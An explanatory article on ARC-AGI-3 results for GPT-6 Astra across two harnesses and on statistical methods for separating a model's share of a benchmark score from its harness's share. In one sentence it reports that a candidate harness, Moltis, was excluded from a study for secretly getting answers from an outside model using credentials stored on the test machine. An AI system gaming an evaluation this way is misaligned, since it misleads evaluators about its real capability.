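When Astra arrived in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done with Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the Semi-Private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

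| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The 62.7% score comes from maximum effort and the 99.9% score from high effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, a difference of 35.9 points. The difference is 45.1 points at high effort and 80.5 points at low effort.

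The effort setting matters a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, where the highest and lowest scores are only 3.2 points apart. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, and ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each test once. We can therefore infer very little from the order of the Provider Adapter scores, and the increase from 98.6% to 99.9% may be luck.

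In the Standard harness, more reasoning effort doesn't always raise the score. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning set to none, fell to 17.5% at low effort, and then improved at each further step. The drop is equivalent to nearly ten whole games, so chance seems an unlikely explanation, and ARC Prize doesn't offer one. Perhaps with reasoning turned off, a model works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while at low effort it reasons briefly in private and then loses the result. Comparing the notes Astra wrote at the two settings could help test this.

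The 96.7% score with reasoning set to none is probably the most informative number in the table. It is 34 points above Astra's best Standard score. If the setting leaves no private reasoning to preserve, preserving it can't explain the rise from 35.2% to 96.7%, and most of the gain must come from how the Provider Adapter handles the rest of the history. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize didn't test either feature alone.

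The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. Across 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.66 times faster. Because these include public games, there could have been up to 480 combinations (80 games at six effort levels). The savings might differ on games that Astra couldn't solve in the Standard harness. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels.

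### ARC Prize's two questions

ARC Prize responded to the discrepancy by saying that the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness measures how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the context-management features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize promised to publish both kinds of result on its leaderboard, with a label on each.

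ARC Prize also defended the Standard harness on its merits. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve the games, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve them with this harness. Astra partly succeeded, and it invented a compact notation for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a planned series of changes to the mechanisms in one game.

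But ARC Prize's testing policy also aims to give humans and AI systems the same test, and by that standard the Provider Adapter has a good claim to be the fairer harness. Human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, rather than losing it after each move and relying on notes. ARC Prize gave them no scratch pad. Which harness is fairer depends on whether we treat memory as part of the player or as an aid, and the benchmark's rules don't settle that.

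The testing policy defines a Provider Adapter fairly loosely. It describes "provider-designed context-management features" and gives preserved reasoning and compaction as examples, but no complete list. The definition omits Chollet's July condition that the features must be general and available to every customer. Code execution and other added tools are off by default, and ARC Prize promises to disclose any exception. The policy also caps spending on a single Semi-Private run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more.

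It is harder to tell whether ARC Prize has since tested other developers' models with an adapter. Its *Results* page, with entries up to 20 November 2026, lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The page doesn't name the harness for any of them, although ARC Prize had promised such labels. The scores are much closer to Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter than to its 62.7% in the Standard harness, but newer models might do better in the Standard harness. GPT-6 is listed at 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter result.

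### The comparison that spread

The comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison and admitted that TNW had printed it too. The mistake was avoidable, since Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) gave both of Astra's scores with their harnesses on launch day. It is still easy to make from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same unlabelled column.

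These are the available scores for the two models, all at maximum effort:

| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (Semi-Private), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public, OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (Semi-Private) | 98.6% (Semi-Private) |

The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%. This makes Astra's lead 54.9 points instead of 92.1, which is still a very large improvement in about two months. The right-hand column doesn't allow a like-for-like comparison because ARC Prize has published no Provider Adapter score for Sol on the Semi-Private games.

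Even the like-for-like pair may not be perfectly matched. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a thread posted before either model was tested, ARC Prize said it would impose a hard limit on spending per game. If it held Sol to a limit and spent $26,098 on Astra, the difference in spending could explain a little of the gap. ARC Prize also announced that it had reworded the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry context forward. This doesn't affect the comparison between Sol and Astra, since both came later, but it complicates comparisons with the models tested at launch, such as Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%.

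### Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% and 99.95%

An Anthropic model has a similar pair of scores. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for the model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95% with the same model and presents the two figures side by side. Strands Agents makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, so the higher score is a vendor's result for its own product.

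The post doesn't name the set of games, but it mentions that the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games". The public set has 25 games and the Semi-Private set has 55, so Strands almost certainly used the public one. ARC Prize's 30.16% is a Semi-Private score. A score on one set can't be converted to a score on the other, because ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. It called the public games materially easier in its April paper, but said in its later testing policy that they are harder and that Semi-Private scores should be higher.

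The public games do allow a rougher comparison. ARC Prize reported that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* put the total that any model had solved at six. Opus 5 therefore finished five or six of the 25 games in ARC Prize's test, while Strands says Opus 5 finished all 25 in its own test. If Strands is right, the effect is very large, even without a matching percentage.

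Much of the gap between the two scores would come from tools. ARC Prize gave Opus 5 no tools, whereas Strands let it search files and run scripts. Strands describes its harness as the one developers use in production, but the code in the post includes game-specific parts taken from a research harness called PRO-LONG.

High scores on the public games call for particular caution because anyone can study those games in advance. ARC Prize showed this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. ARC Prize directs results like Strands' to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported and several public-set entries reach 99% or more. A general-purpose harness doesn't guarantee success. For example, ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, with memory and code execution, scored 5.2%.

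### The PRO-LONG harness

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the memory problem by adding a log file to an ordinary coding agent, Codex for GPT models and Claude Code for Claude models. The harness appends every action, the model's stated plan and the resulting grid to the log. Nothing in the log is summarised or deleted, and the model searches it with code. In one game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the rules it had inferred, replayed its recorded moves in the simulator, and revised a rule when the predicted grids didn't match the real ones.

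On the public games, with up to 500 actions per game, Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% and GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2%. With a larger action budget, Fable 5 reached 97.4% in the better of two runs. Adding the log to the same coding agents raised their scores by 15.7 to 21.0 points, with an average of 18.0, so Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 must have scored above 20% without it. Both had scored 0.5% or less in ARC Prize's bare harness, but those scores were on the Semi-Private games.

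The log helped most where the current grid doesn't reveal how the game works. One game has a "rewind" that creates a ghost, which repeats the player's earlier path and can hold a switch open. The player has to remember that path to plan around the ghost. This benefit fits OpenAI's explanation of Sol's low score, since preserving the history helped in both cases, though the methods were quite different.

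ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, but published no score. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize describes PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

### Where the ability lies

The evidence contradicts TNW's headline that the number came from a harness and not the model. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games. Astra scored 98.6% with the same kinds of features, so the model must account for much of the difference, even allowing for the change of games. In the Standard harness, where neither model had these features, Astra's 62.7% was also far above Sol's score.

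Treating 62.7% as the limit of Astra's ability to work out unfamiliar games would be just as wrong. The Provider Adapter didn't give Astra the rules or a method for finding them. Astra still had to do the exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning that ARC Prize says the benchmark tests. The score can therefore be credited to Astra under ComtradeBench's condition that the model must make every decision the benchmark claims to test. That condition would not be met if choosing what to remember counts as part of modelling, because compaction takes some of that choice away from the model.

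Other harnesses provide much more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games where it had scored 13.3% and 38.3%. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the history and use it to plan. The group also reran every game on which Sol scored below 80 and kept the better result. Sol could clearly write such programs, but people chose the method, and figuring out how to investigate an unfamiliar game is much of what ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to test.

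Two sets of runs would resolve much of what remains unclear. Testing Astra with retained reasoning alone and with compaction alone would show which one it depends on. Testing Sol in the Provider Adapter on the Semi-Private games would supply the score missing from the comparison between the two models. Neither would show whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, which could raise its score in both harnesses.

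## Separating the model's share of a score from the harness's

At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 36 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was scored only in the other harness, so we can't tell how much of that gain to credit to the harness alone. If the Provider Adapter also raised Sol's score by about 36 points, we could credit that gain to the harness. If it raised Sol's score by only five, most of Astra's gain would come from how well that model and harness suit each other, which statisticians call an interaction.

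### Two models in two harnesses

In the two-by-two grid that Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept as a minimum, the harnesses need to differ in some way that should affect the work, such as how they compress the history or report errors. Everything else stays the same, and each control rules out a different false explanation for a gap between two scores:

| What stays the same | What could otherwise explain the gap |
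|---|---|
| Tasks | One pair of model and harness had easier problems |
| Time and step limits | One pair had longer to work |
| Environment | One pair had a faster machine, or software that the other lacked |
| Scorer | A more lenient check passed one pair's work |
| Model version and settings | The developer updated the model between runs, or one pair used more reasoning effort |

Finished harnesses come with their own limits, which may have to be changed to give each one an equal budget. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. They raised the time limit of one harness, OpenClaw, from its default 900 seconds to the one hour allowed for every other run. They also relaxed OpenClaw's cap on output length, which had been cutting off tool calls on 15 of the 32 clinical-calculation tasks, and ZeroClaw's limit of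 about 11 rounds, after which that harness stopped offering the model any tools. Without these changes, a low score could have been due only to a short time limit, though the results may be less useful to someone who wants to know how the products perform as shipped.

The group also traced each harness's network traffic before admitting it to the study, to confirm that it used the right model. They excluded one candidate, Moltis, because it was getting its answers from an outside model, using credentials stored on the test machine.

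### Splitting a score into parts

Once the grid is complete, an analyst can split every score into five parts. Wang and colleagues write the score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *k* as

*y*ₘₕₖ = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₕ + *γ*ₘₕ + *ε*ₘₕₖ

- *μ* is the grand mean, the average of all the scores.
- *α*ₘ is the model effect, the distance between the model's average across all harnesses and the grand mean.
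- *β*ₕ is the harness effect, the distance between the harness's average across all models and the grand mean.
- *γ*ₘₕ is the interaction, the part of the pair's average score that the first three terms leave unexplained.
- *ε*ₘₕₖ is the run-to-run error, the distance between one run and the average for that pair.

For example, in Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 and 38. The grand mean is 31 tasks. Claude's average of 27.5 gives it a model effect of −3.5, and the OpenHands average of 33.5 gives that harness an effect of +2.5. If these effects simply added, Claude would solve 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks in OpenHands. It solved 36, so the interaction is +6.

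To compare the parts across a whole grid, the analyst squares them and adds them up. With *a* models, *b* harnesses and *r* runs of each pair, the sums of squares are

- SS_model = *br* Σ *α*ₘ²
- SS_harness = *ar* Σ *β*ₕ²
- SS_interaction = *r* Σ *γ*ₘₕ²
- SS_error = Σ *ε*ₘₕₖ²

If every pair has the same number of runs, these four add up to the total variation of the scores around the grand mean. In the Claude and GPT example, the interaction makes up about 66% of the total, the model effect 22% and the harness effect 11%. But each pair ran only once, so we can't tell how much of that 66% is run-to-run error. Separating that error from the interaction takes at least two runs of each pair.

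### A grid of three models and three harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 (from the Chinese company Z.ai), GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They chose the tasks at random while roughly keeping the full benchmark's mix of difficulty. Each model attempted every task twice in each harness, with a limit of 50 steps per task and 120 seconds per step. They put the total cost of the runs at about $216.

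The three harnesses are versions of one design, and each does more than the last:

- *H*₁, the minimal version, adds every step to the prompt in order, lists all the tools with long descriptions and passes on raw error messages. It doesn't retry failed tool calls or check the model's work.
- *H*₂ summarises older steps, retrieves the five most relevant ones and shows only the tools that suit the task. It puts error messages in a standard format and retries failed calls up to three times.
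- *H*₃ adds a check after each step, looks for repeated actions and contradictions, and can return to an earlier checkpoint when it detects a problem.

These are the pass rates, averaged over the two runs:

| Model | *H*₁ | *H*₂ | *H*₃ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
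| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

The group summarised the grid with two quantities, both in squared percentage points. Harness variance is the variance of one model's scores across the harnesses. It was 29.56 for GLM, 12.17 for GPT and 13.72 for Kimi, with an average of 18.48. Model variance is the variance of the models' scores within one harness. It was 1.72 in *H*₁, 1.17 in *H*₂ and 4.22 in *H*₃, with an average of 2.37. Average harness variance was therefore 7.80 times average model variance.

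The decomposition gives more detail. The figures below and all later calculations on this grid are arithmetic on the published scores and do not come from the paper.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share of variation between the nine averages |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 10.1 | 3% |
| Harness | 300.1 | 88% |
| Interaction | 32.6 | 9% |
| Run-to-run error | 3.0 | not included |

On these tasks, the choice of harness mattered far more than the choice of model. The interaction was also about three times as large as the model effect, which the ratio of 7.80 doesn't reveal. Wang and colleagues proved why. In a complete grid with *N* scores in total and equal numbers of runs,

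average harness variance = (SS_harness + SS_interaction) / *N*

average model variance = (SS_model + SS_interaction) / *N*

When a model moves from one harness to another, its score changes because of both the harness effect and the interaction, so harness variance includes both. Model variance likewise includes the interaction. Here *N* is 18, and the formulas give the expected values of 18.48 for harness variance and 2.37 for model variance. But about three-quarters of the model variance is interaction. Without the interaction, the variance from the harness is about 30 times the variance from the model.

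A ratio near one can be even more misleading. For Claude and GPT in OpenHands and PI, two-thirds of the variation comes from the interaction between model and harness, yet the ratio is 0.88, which suggests that models and harnesses matter about equally. An evaluator who publishes the ratio should therefore report the interaction beside it. Stating the definition also helps, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the label for model variance in two ways. In their general formula it means the model effect alone, which would be 0.56 on this grid instead of 2.37.

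### How the choice of models and harnesses affects the ratio

The ratio of 7.80 depends heavily on what the group put in the grid. The group chose the three models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard in April 2026 were nearly equal (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), and such models are likely to show little model variance. If Kimi had scored 10 points lower in every harness, harness variance would still be 18.48, but model variance would be 30.89 and the ratio would fall to 0.60. Wang and colleagues saw a similar drop on their medical memory tasks, from 1.45 with three models to 0.64 with five.

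Comparing close models makes sense because a buyer is usually choosing between a few leading ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable capability. But this limit partly determines the result, because "comparable" means that the models' scores are already close. They acknowledge that harnesses also affect the leaderboard they used to judge comparability.

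The weakest harness also raises the ratio, by increasing the harness variance. The group built *H*₁ as a baseline, without the error recovery and checks that the other two have. If we leave it out, average harness variance falls from 18.48 to 9.02 and the ratio falls to 3.3, or 4.5 with the usual correction for small samples. Including *H*₁ is defensible, because people do use minimal harnesses such as mini-SWE-agent. But the difference between two well-built harnesses is probably smaller than the full grid suggests.

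All three harnesses also came from the same team. Independent products may differ in ways this grid doesn't cover, so the true ratio for a buyer could be higher or lower.

### How much the ranking reversals can show

GPT-5.4 came first in *H*₁, Kimi in *H*₂ and GLM in *H*₃. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count a ranking reversal whenever two models swap places between two harnesses. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, six of which were reversals. Six is the maximum, because two models can finish in only two orders, so each pair of models must finish in the same order in at least two of the three harnesses.

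This is weaker evidence than it looks that rankings depend on the harness, because the gaps between the models are small. The largest, between GLM and Kimi in *H*₃, is 5 points, or five of the 100 tasks, and the smallest are 0.5 points.

On these tasks, the two runs of each pair never differed by more than one task. The standard deviation of a single run is about 0.6 points, roughly what we would see if a coin toss decided one or two tasks and the others came out the same way every time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend partial eta-squared, which is SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error). Here it is 0.92, so nearly all of the interaction would probably reappear if the same tasks were run again.

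Even so, three of the six reversals are fragile because they depend on two near-ties. In the first run, GLM and Kimi tied at 52 in *H*₁ and GPT and Kimi tied at 59 in *H*₂, which leaves only three reversals in that run.

A more serious problem is that readers want to know how the models would do on other tasks. If we treat the 100 tasks as a random sample, a pass rate of 58% has a standard error of about 4.9 points. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, because only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails affect the gap. If there are *d* such tasks, the standard error of the gap is roughly √*d* points. With 20 of them, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so the gap must be almost 9 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

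None of the gaps between models is statistically significant. Even the 5-point gap between GLM and Kimi would fail the test in the most favourable case, where GLM solved five tasks that Kimi missed and Kimi solved none that GLM missed. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, about 6% of the time. If models disagree on 20% of tasks, an evaluator would need roughly 300 tasks for a 5-point gap to pass the test, and about 1,900 for a 2-point gap, which is more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

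The number of reversals isn't persuasive either. If the three models were equally good and each harness put them in a random order, all six reversals would appear in 17 of 36 cases, or about 47% of the time.

The reversals show that these 100 tasks can't establish a ranking of the three models that holds across harnesses, but they are not good evidence that GLM is generally the best model for a harness like *H*₃. The most relevant evidence for that claim is that GLM gained 9 points between *H*₂ and *H*₃ while Kimi gained 1.5. The 7.5-point difference is large compared with the run-to-run error, but it may not hold on a new set of tasks.

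The effect of the harness has much better support. All three models improved at both steps. From *H*₁ to *H*₃, GLM gained 13 points and the other two gained 8.5 each. If each model's result changed on 20 tasks, GLM's gain would be about three standard errors and the others just under two. Together, these gains are strong evidence that *H*₃ was better than *H*₁.

### Finding which part of the harness did the work

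The grid shows that *H*₃ beat *H*₁, but not why. Between *H*₁ and *H*₂, the group changed more than a dozen settings at once, including the history, the tool descriptions, the error messages and the retries. After reading the logs, they reported that *H*₂ helped mainly by reducing malformed outputs and repeated exploration, while the checks in *H*₃ caught failed edits and fixes that broke other parts of the program. This is plausible, but no one can tell from the logs whether a run would have succeeded with only one of those features.

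A more direct test removes one component and leaves everything else alone. Wang and colleagues built a small harness, MH-Lab, to do this. Its three switches control compaction (which the group calls context management), a written plan that the model sees on every turn, and whether the model sees all its tools directly or has to search for them. They ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B with everything on, then with one component off at a time.

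The largest effect came from context management on the browser tasks, in which the agent works through hospital and insurance websites. Qwen scored 0.44 out of 1 with the full harness, and removing the summaries lowered its score by 0.39 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.57). Without the summaries, the history outgrew the space available in 67 of 72 runs. On clinical calculations, where the histories were short, removing the summaries made almost no difference.

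This effect is large partly because the group limited each request to 65,536 tokens, well below what the models can take in, to make the harness summarise. In the commercial and open-source harnesses they had tested at full context size, only 2–5% of runs involved summarising. If summarising occurs in 5% of runs, it can change the average score by at most 5 points, which would be hard to detect in a study of this size. The 0.39 therefore measures how much summaries matter when space is short, and most ordinary runs would lose much less.

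The effect of a single component can depend on the model, just as the effect of a whole harness can. Removing the plan made no difference to Qwen's average score on the browser tasks, but it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.18. Without a plan, GPT-OSS-120B gave up after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5.

Removing components one at a time can also mislead, because one component may make up for the loss of another. When Wang and colleagues turned off summaries in OpenClaw on the memory tasks, with a reduced context window, Qwen's score fell from 0.62 to 0.44. In a smaller test with the harness Hermes, its score stayed at 0.83, because Hermes can also trim the history and continue. Summaries would look useless to someone who had tested only Hermes. The effects of separate removals therefore won't necessarily add up to the effect of the whole harness. To find out how components depend on each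 other, an evaluator has to test combinations of them. MH-Lab's main experiment covered four of the eight possible combinations of its three switches.

### Estimating both shares from incomplete leaderboards

A factorial comparison needs a result for every pairing of model and harness, but public leaderboards lack many of these results because teams submit different models in different harnesses and nobody runs the remaining pairs. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimates model and harness effects from these incomplete records using item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who have answered different questions.

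The method gives every task a difficulty, *β*ⱼ, every model an ability, *θ*ₘ, and every harness an ability, *θ*ₛ. (This *β* is unrelated to the harness effect in the earlier formula.) The probability that model *m* in harness *s* solves task *j* is

*P* = *σ*(*θ*ₘ + *θ*ₛ − *β*ⱼ), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

The agent has a 50% chance of success when the model's ability and the harness's ability add up to the task's difficulty. Fitting the formula to thousands of recorded successes and failures estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once. This works even if not every model has been run in every harness, because models and harnesses recur in different pairs. For example, if model A was run in two harnesses and model B in one of them, the shared harness links the two models' results.

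Ge and colleagues used results from four coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. To test the method, they hid the results of some model-harness pairs, kept other results for the same models and harnesses, and predicted which tasks the hidden pairs would solve. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.852 and 0.839 for predictions based on each task's average success rate alone.

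Ge and colleagues go further than their tests allow when they take the accuracy of the formula, which has no interaction term, as evidence that model and harness abilities add up independently. When they replaced the sum of the two abilities with either the larger or the smaller one, AUC on SWE-bench Verified fell only from 0.939 to 0.937 in both cases. The three versions describe very different ways for a model and a harness to work together, and since AUC barely separates them, it is unlikely to detect a modest interaction. The data also include models as far apart as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the accuracy probably comes from telling weak models from strong ones and easy tasks from hard ones.

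Another check has a similar limitation. Ge and colleagues estimated the models' abilities from Terminal-Bench runs in a single harness, Terminus 2, and found a correlation of 0.974 with the estimates from all the harnesses. But the average model had been tested in only about three harnesses, including Terminus 2, so the two sets of estimates share a lot of data. The group says the small number of harnesses per model may explain the close match.

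Because the formula leaves out the interaction and adds the same harness ability to every model, it ranks the models in the same order in every harness. On the grid of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, an additive estimate would put GPT first, GLM second and Kimi third in all three harnesses. The method can therefore estimate how good a model is on average, but it can't show whether the ranking depends on the harness.

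The harness estimates need particular care because 46 of the 72 harnesses appear only once, and Ge and colleagues found that a harness seen once with a strong model tends to get a high ability estimate. Their ranking puts Claude Code 65th, with an ability of −0.713, slightly below Terminus 2 at −0.490. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task in Claude Code, these estimates imply a chance of about 56% in Terminus 2. This has some direct support, since Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench in Terminus 2 and three other harnesses than in Claude Code.

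The additive assumption is also most likely to fail for native harnesses. If a harness appears only with its developer's models, the data can't show whether it is good in general or just suits those models, and the formula counts both effects as the harness's ability. Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption may stop holding as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses. An evaluator could test the assumption by running a few of the missing pairs, such as a rival's model in a native harness, and comparing the scores with the formula's predictions.

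## How large the harness's share has proved, and why studies disagree

Studies disagree about the size of the harness's share, partly because they compared different sets of models and harnesses and sometimes measured different things. One very large study found that models differed about five times as much as harnesses. In contrast, a reanalysis of a public leaderboard found that harnesses explained more of the variation in scores than models did, and harness variance was 7.80 times model variance on the grid of models and harnesses tested by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

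### Two studies in which the model mattered more

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, using more than $300,000 of computing. Each model attempted every task three times in Terminus-2 and three times in its native harness, which was Codex for GPT, Claude Code for Claude and Gemini CLI for Gemini. The paper estimates an effect for each model and each harness, adjusting for benchmark difficulty. Model effects spanned 0.451 and harness effects spanned 0.087, a ratio of 5.2.

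The choice of models made a high ratio likely. The eight included small, cheap models such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so 0.451 is the gap between the weakest and strongest models across three developers' ranges. Someone choosing between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 presumably faces a much smaller gap.

Each native harness also ran only with its own developer's models. The estimated effect of Codex is therefore the average gain for GPT models when they ran in Codex instead of Terminus-2, which reflects both the quality of Codex and how well it suits GPT models.

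Averaging over 54 benchmarks probably reduces the harness effects too. A harness that helps with coding and hurts with web research may have an average effect near zero. Model effects shrink less because, as the team found, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others.

The medical study by Wang and colleagues has no missing pairs. Each of its 25 pairs of model and harness attempted every task three times, for 8,025 runs in total. These are the shares of the variation in scores:

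| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding a fact in a long patient history | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Hospital and insurance websites | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The harness and its interaction with the model account for about a quarter of the variation on average, but 40% on the patient histories. Those histories are too long for a single context window, so it makes sense that the software managing the context matters more there. On the data workflows, even the best pair of model and harness scored only 0.10 out of 1, and luck accounted for slightly more of the variation than the model did.

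A model that fails in every harness increases the share of score differences attributed to the model. On the website tasks, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B never scored above 0.04, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored between 0.32 and 0.47. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.26 in Claude Code but no more than 0.03 in the other four harnesses, and this gap counts mostly as interaction between model and harness.

No single harness was best, either. Wang and colleagues compared the leading harness with the runner-up for each model on each kind of task, and the lead was statistically significant in only two of 20 cases, both Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B.

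### A leaderboard reanalysis that gives harnesses more

Gundlach and colleagues used existing results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in more than one harness. They asked how much of the variation in accuracy is explained by models and how much by harnesses, after accounting for the cost of each run. The benchmark and the cost alone explained about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding harnesses improved the fit more than adding models did.

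Controlling for price changes the question. Suppose one model scores 70% for $10 and another scores 50% for $1. If more expensive runs generally score higher, the calculation attributes part of the 20-point gap to price, and the higher-scoring model gets less credit than in a plain comparison of scores. This is reasonable for a buyer with a fixed budget, but the result doesn't contradict the 5.2, because that figure isn't adjusted for price.

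The leaderboard data also favour harnesses over models. Most harnesses appear on only one benchmark, typically beside a general-purpose harness that runs on all of them. The calculation can therefore give a specialist harness whatever effect fits its own benchmark. Each model gets a single effect across all the benchmarks it ran on, so the calculation can't reflect that a model is excellent at science and poor at booking flights. Gundlach and colleagues knew that harnesses and benchmarks overlap, so they entered the benchmarks first. That keeps the calculation from attributing an easy benchmark's high scores to its harnesses, but model effects still can't vary from one benchmark to another.

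Their price comparisons are more direct. In the strongest cases, switching from the general-purpose harness to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They call the work a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out the analysis under their direction.

The harness's effect on rankings varied widely by benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, models mostly kept their order when the harness changed. On GAIA, which poses questions for general assistants, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order, where 50% would mean no relationship. Starace's *Scaffold effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison planned in advance, also found large effects. Wang and colleagues cite accuracy gaps of up to 28 points from Starace's study, and Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that the study found a statistically significant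 interaction between model and harness. A study that used only GAIA would probably give harnesses a much larger share than one that used only SciCode.

### Similar pass rates at different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with one attempt at each. The harnesses looked similar on pass rate and completely different on tokens used:

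| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The largest gap in pass rate was 8 points, or four tasks, and the others were too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's separate breakdown of failures shows slightly fewer solved tasks in four of the six cells, which would make the largest gap 10 points. Either way, 50 tasks are too few to show that harnesses have little effect on pass rates.

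The 40-fold gap in tokens should be treated more cautiously than it has been. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at roughly 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn. An agent normally resends its instructions and history every turn, so 750 seems far too low, and Goose's total may leave out much of that repeated text. Vats and Golev used each harness's own count. They say that token accounting probably contributes to the gap, but they consider the ratio robust because it uses totals.

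Arjmandi (2026) had to correct an earlier version of *Harness or Model?* because his software treated all harnesses' input counts alike, although some include cached text and others report it separately. The error overstated one harness's costs by roughly five to eight times.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also compared Goose and OpenCode, using other models and tasks, and found a gap far smaller than 40-fold. OpenCode used only about a third more tokens than Goose. Token counts are a poor substitute for cost, however, because providers charge much less for cached text. Goose cost slightly more per task, at $0.28 against OpenCode's $0.24.

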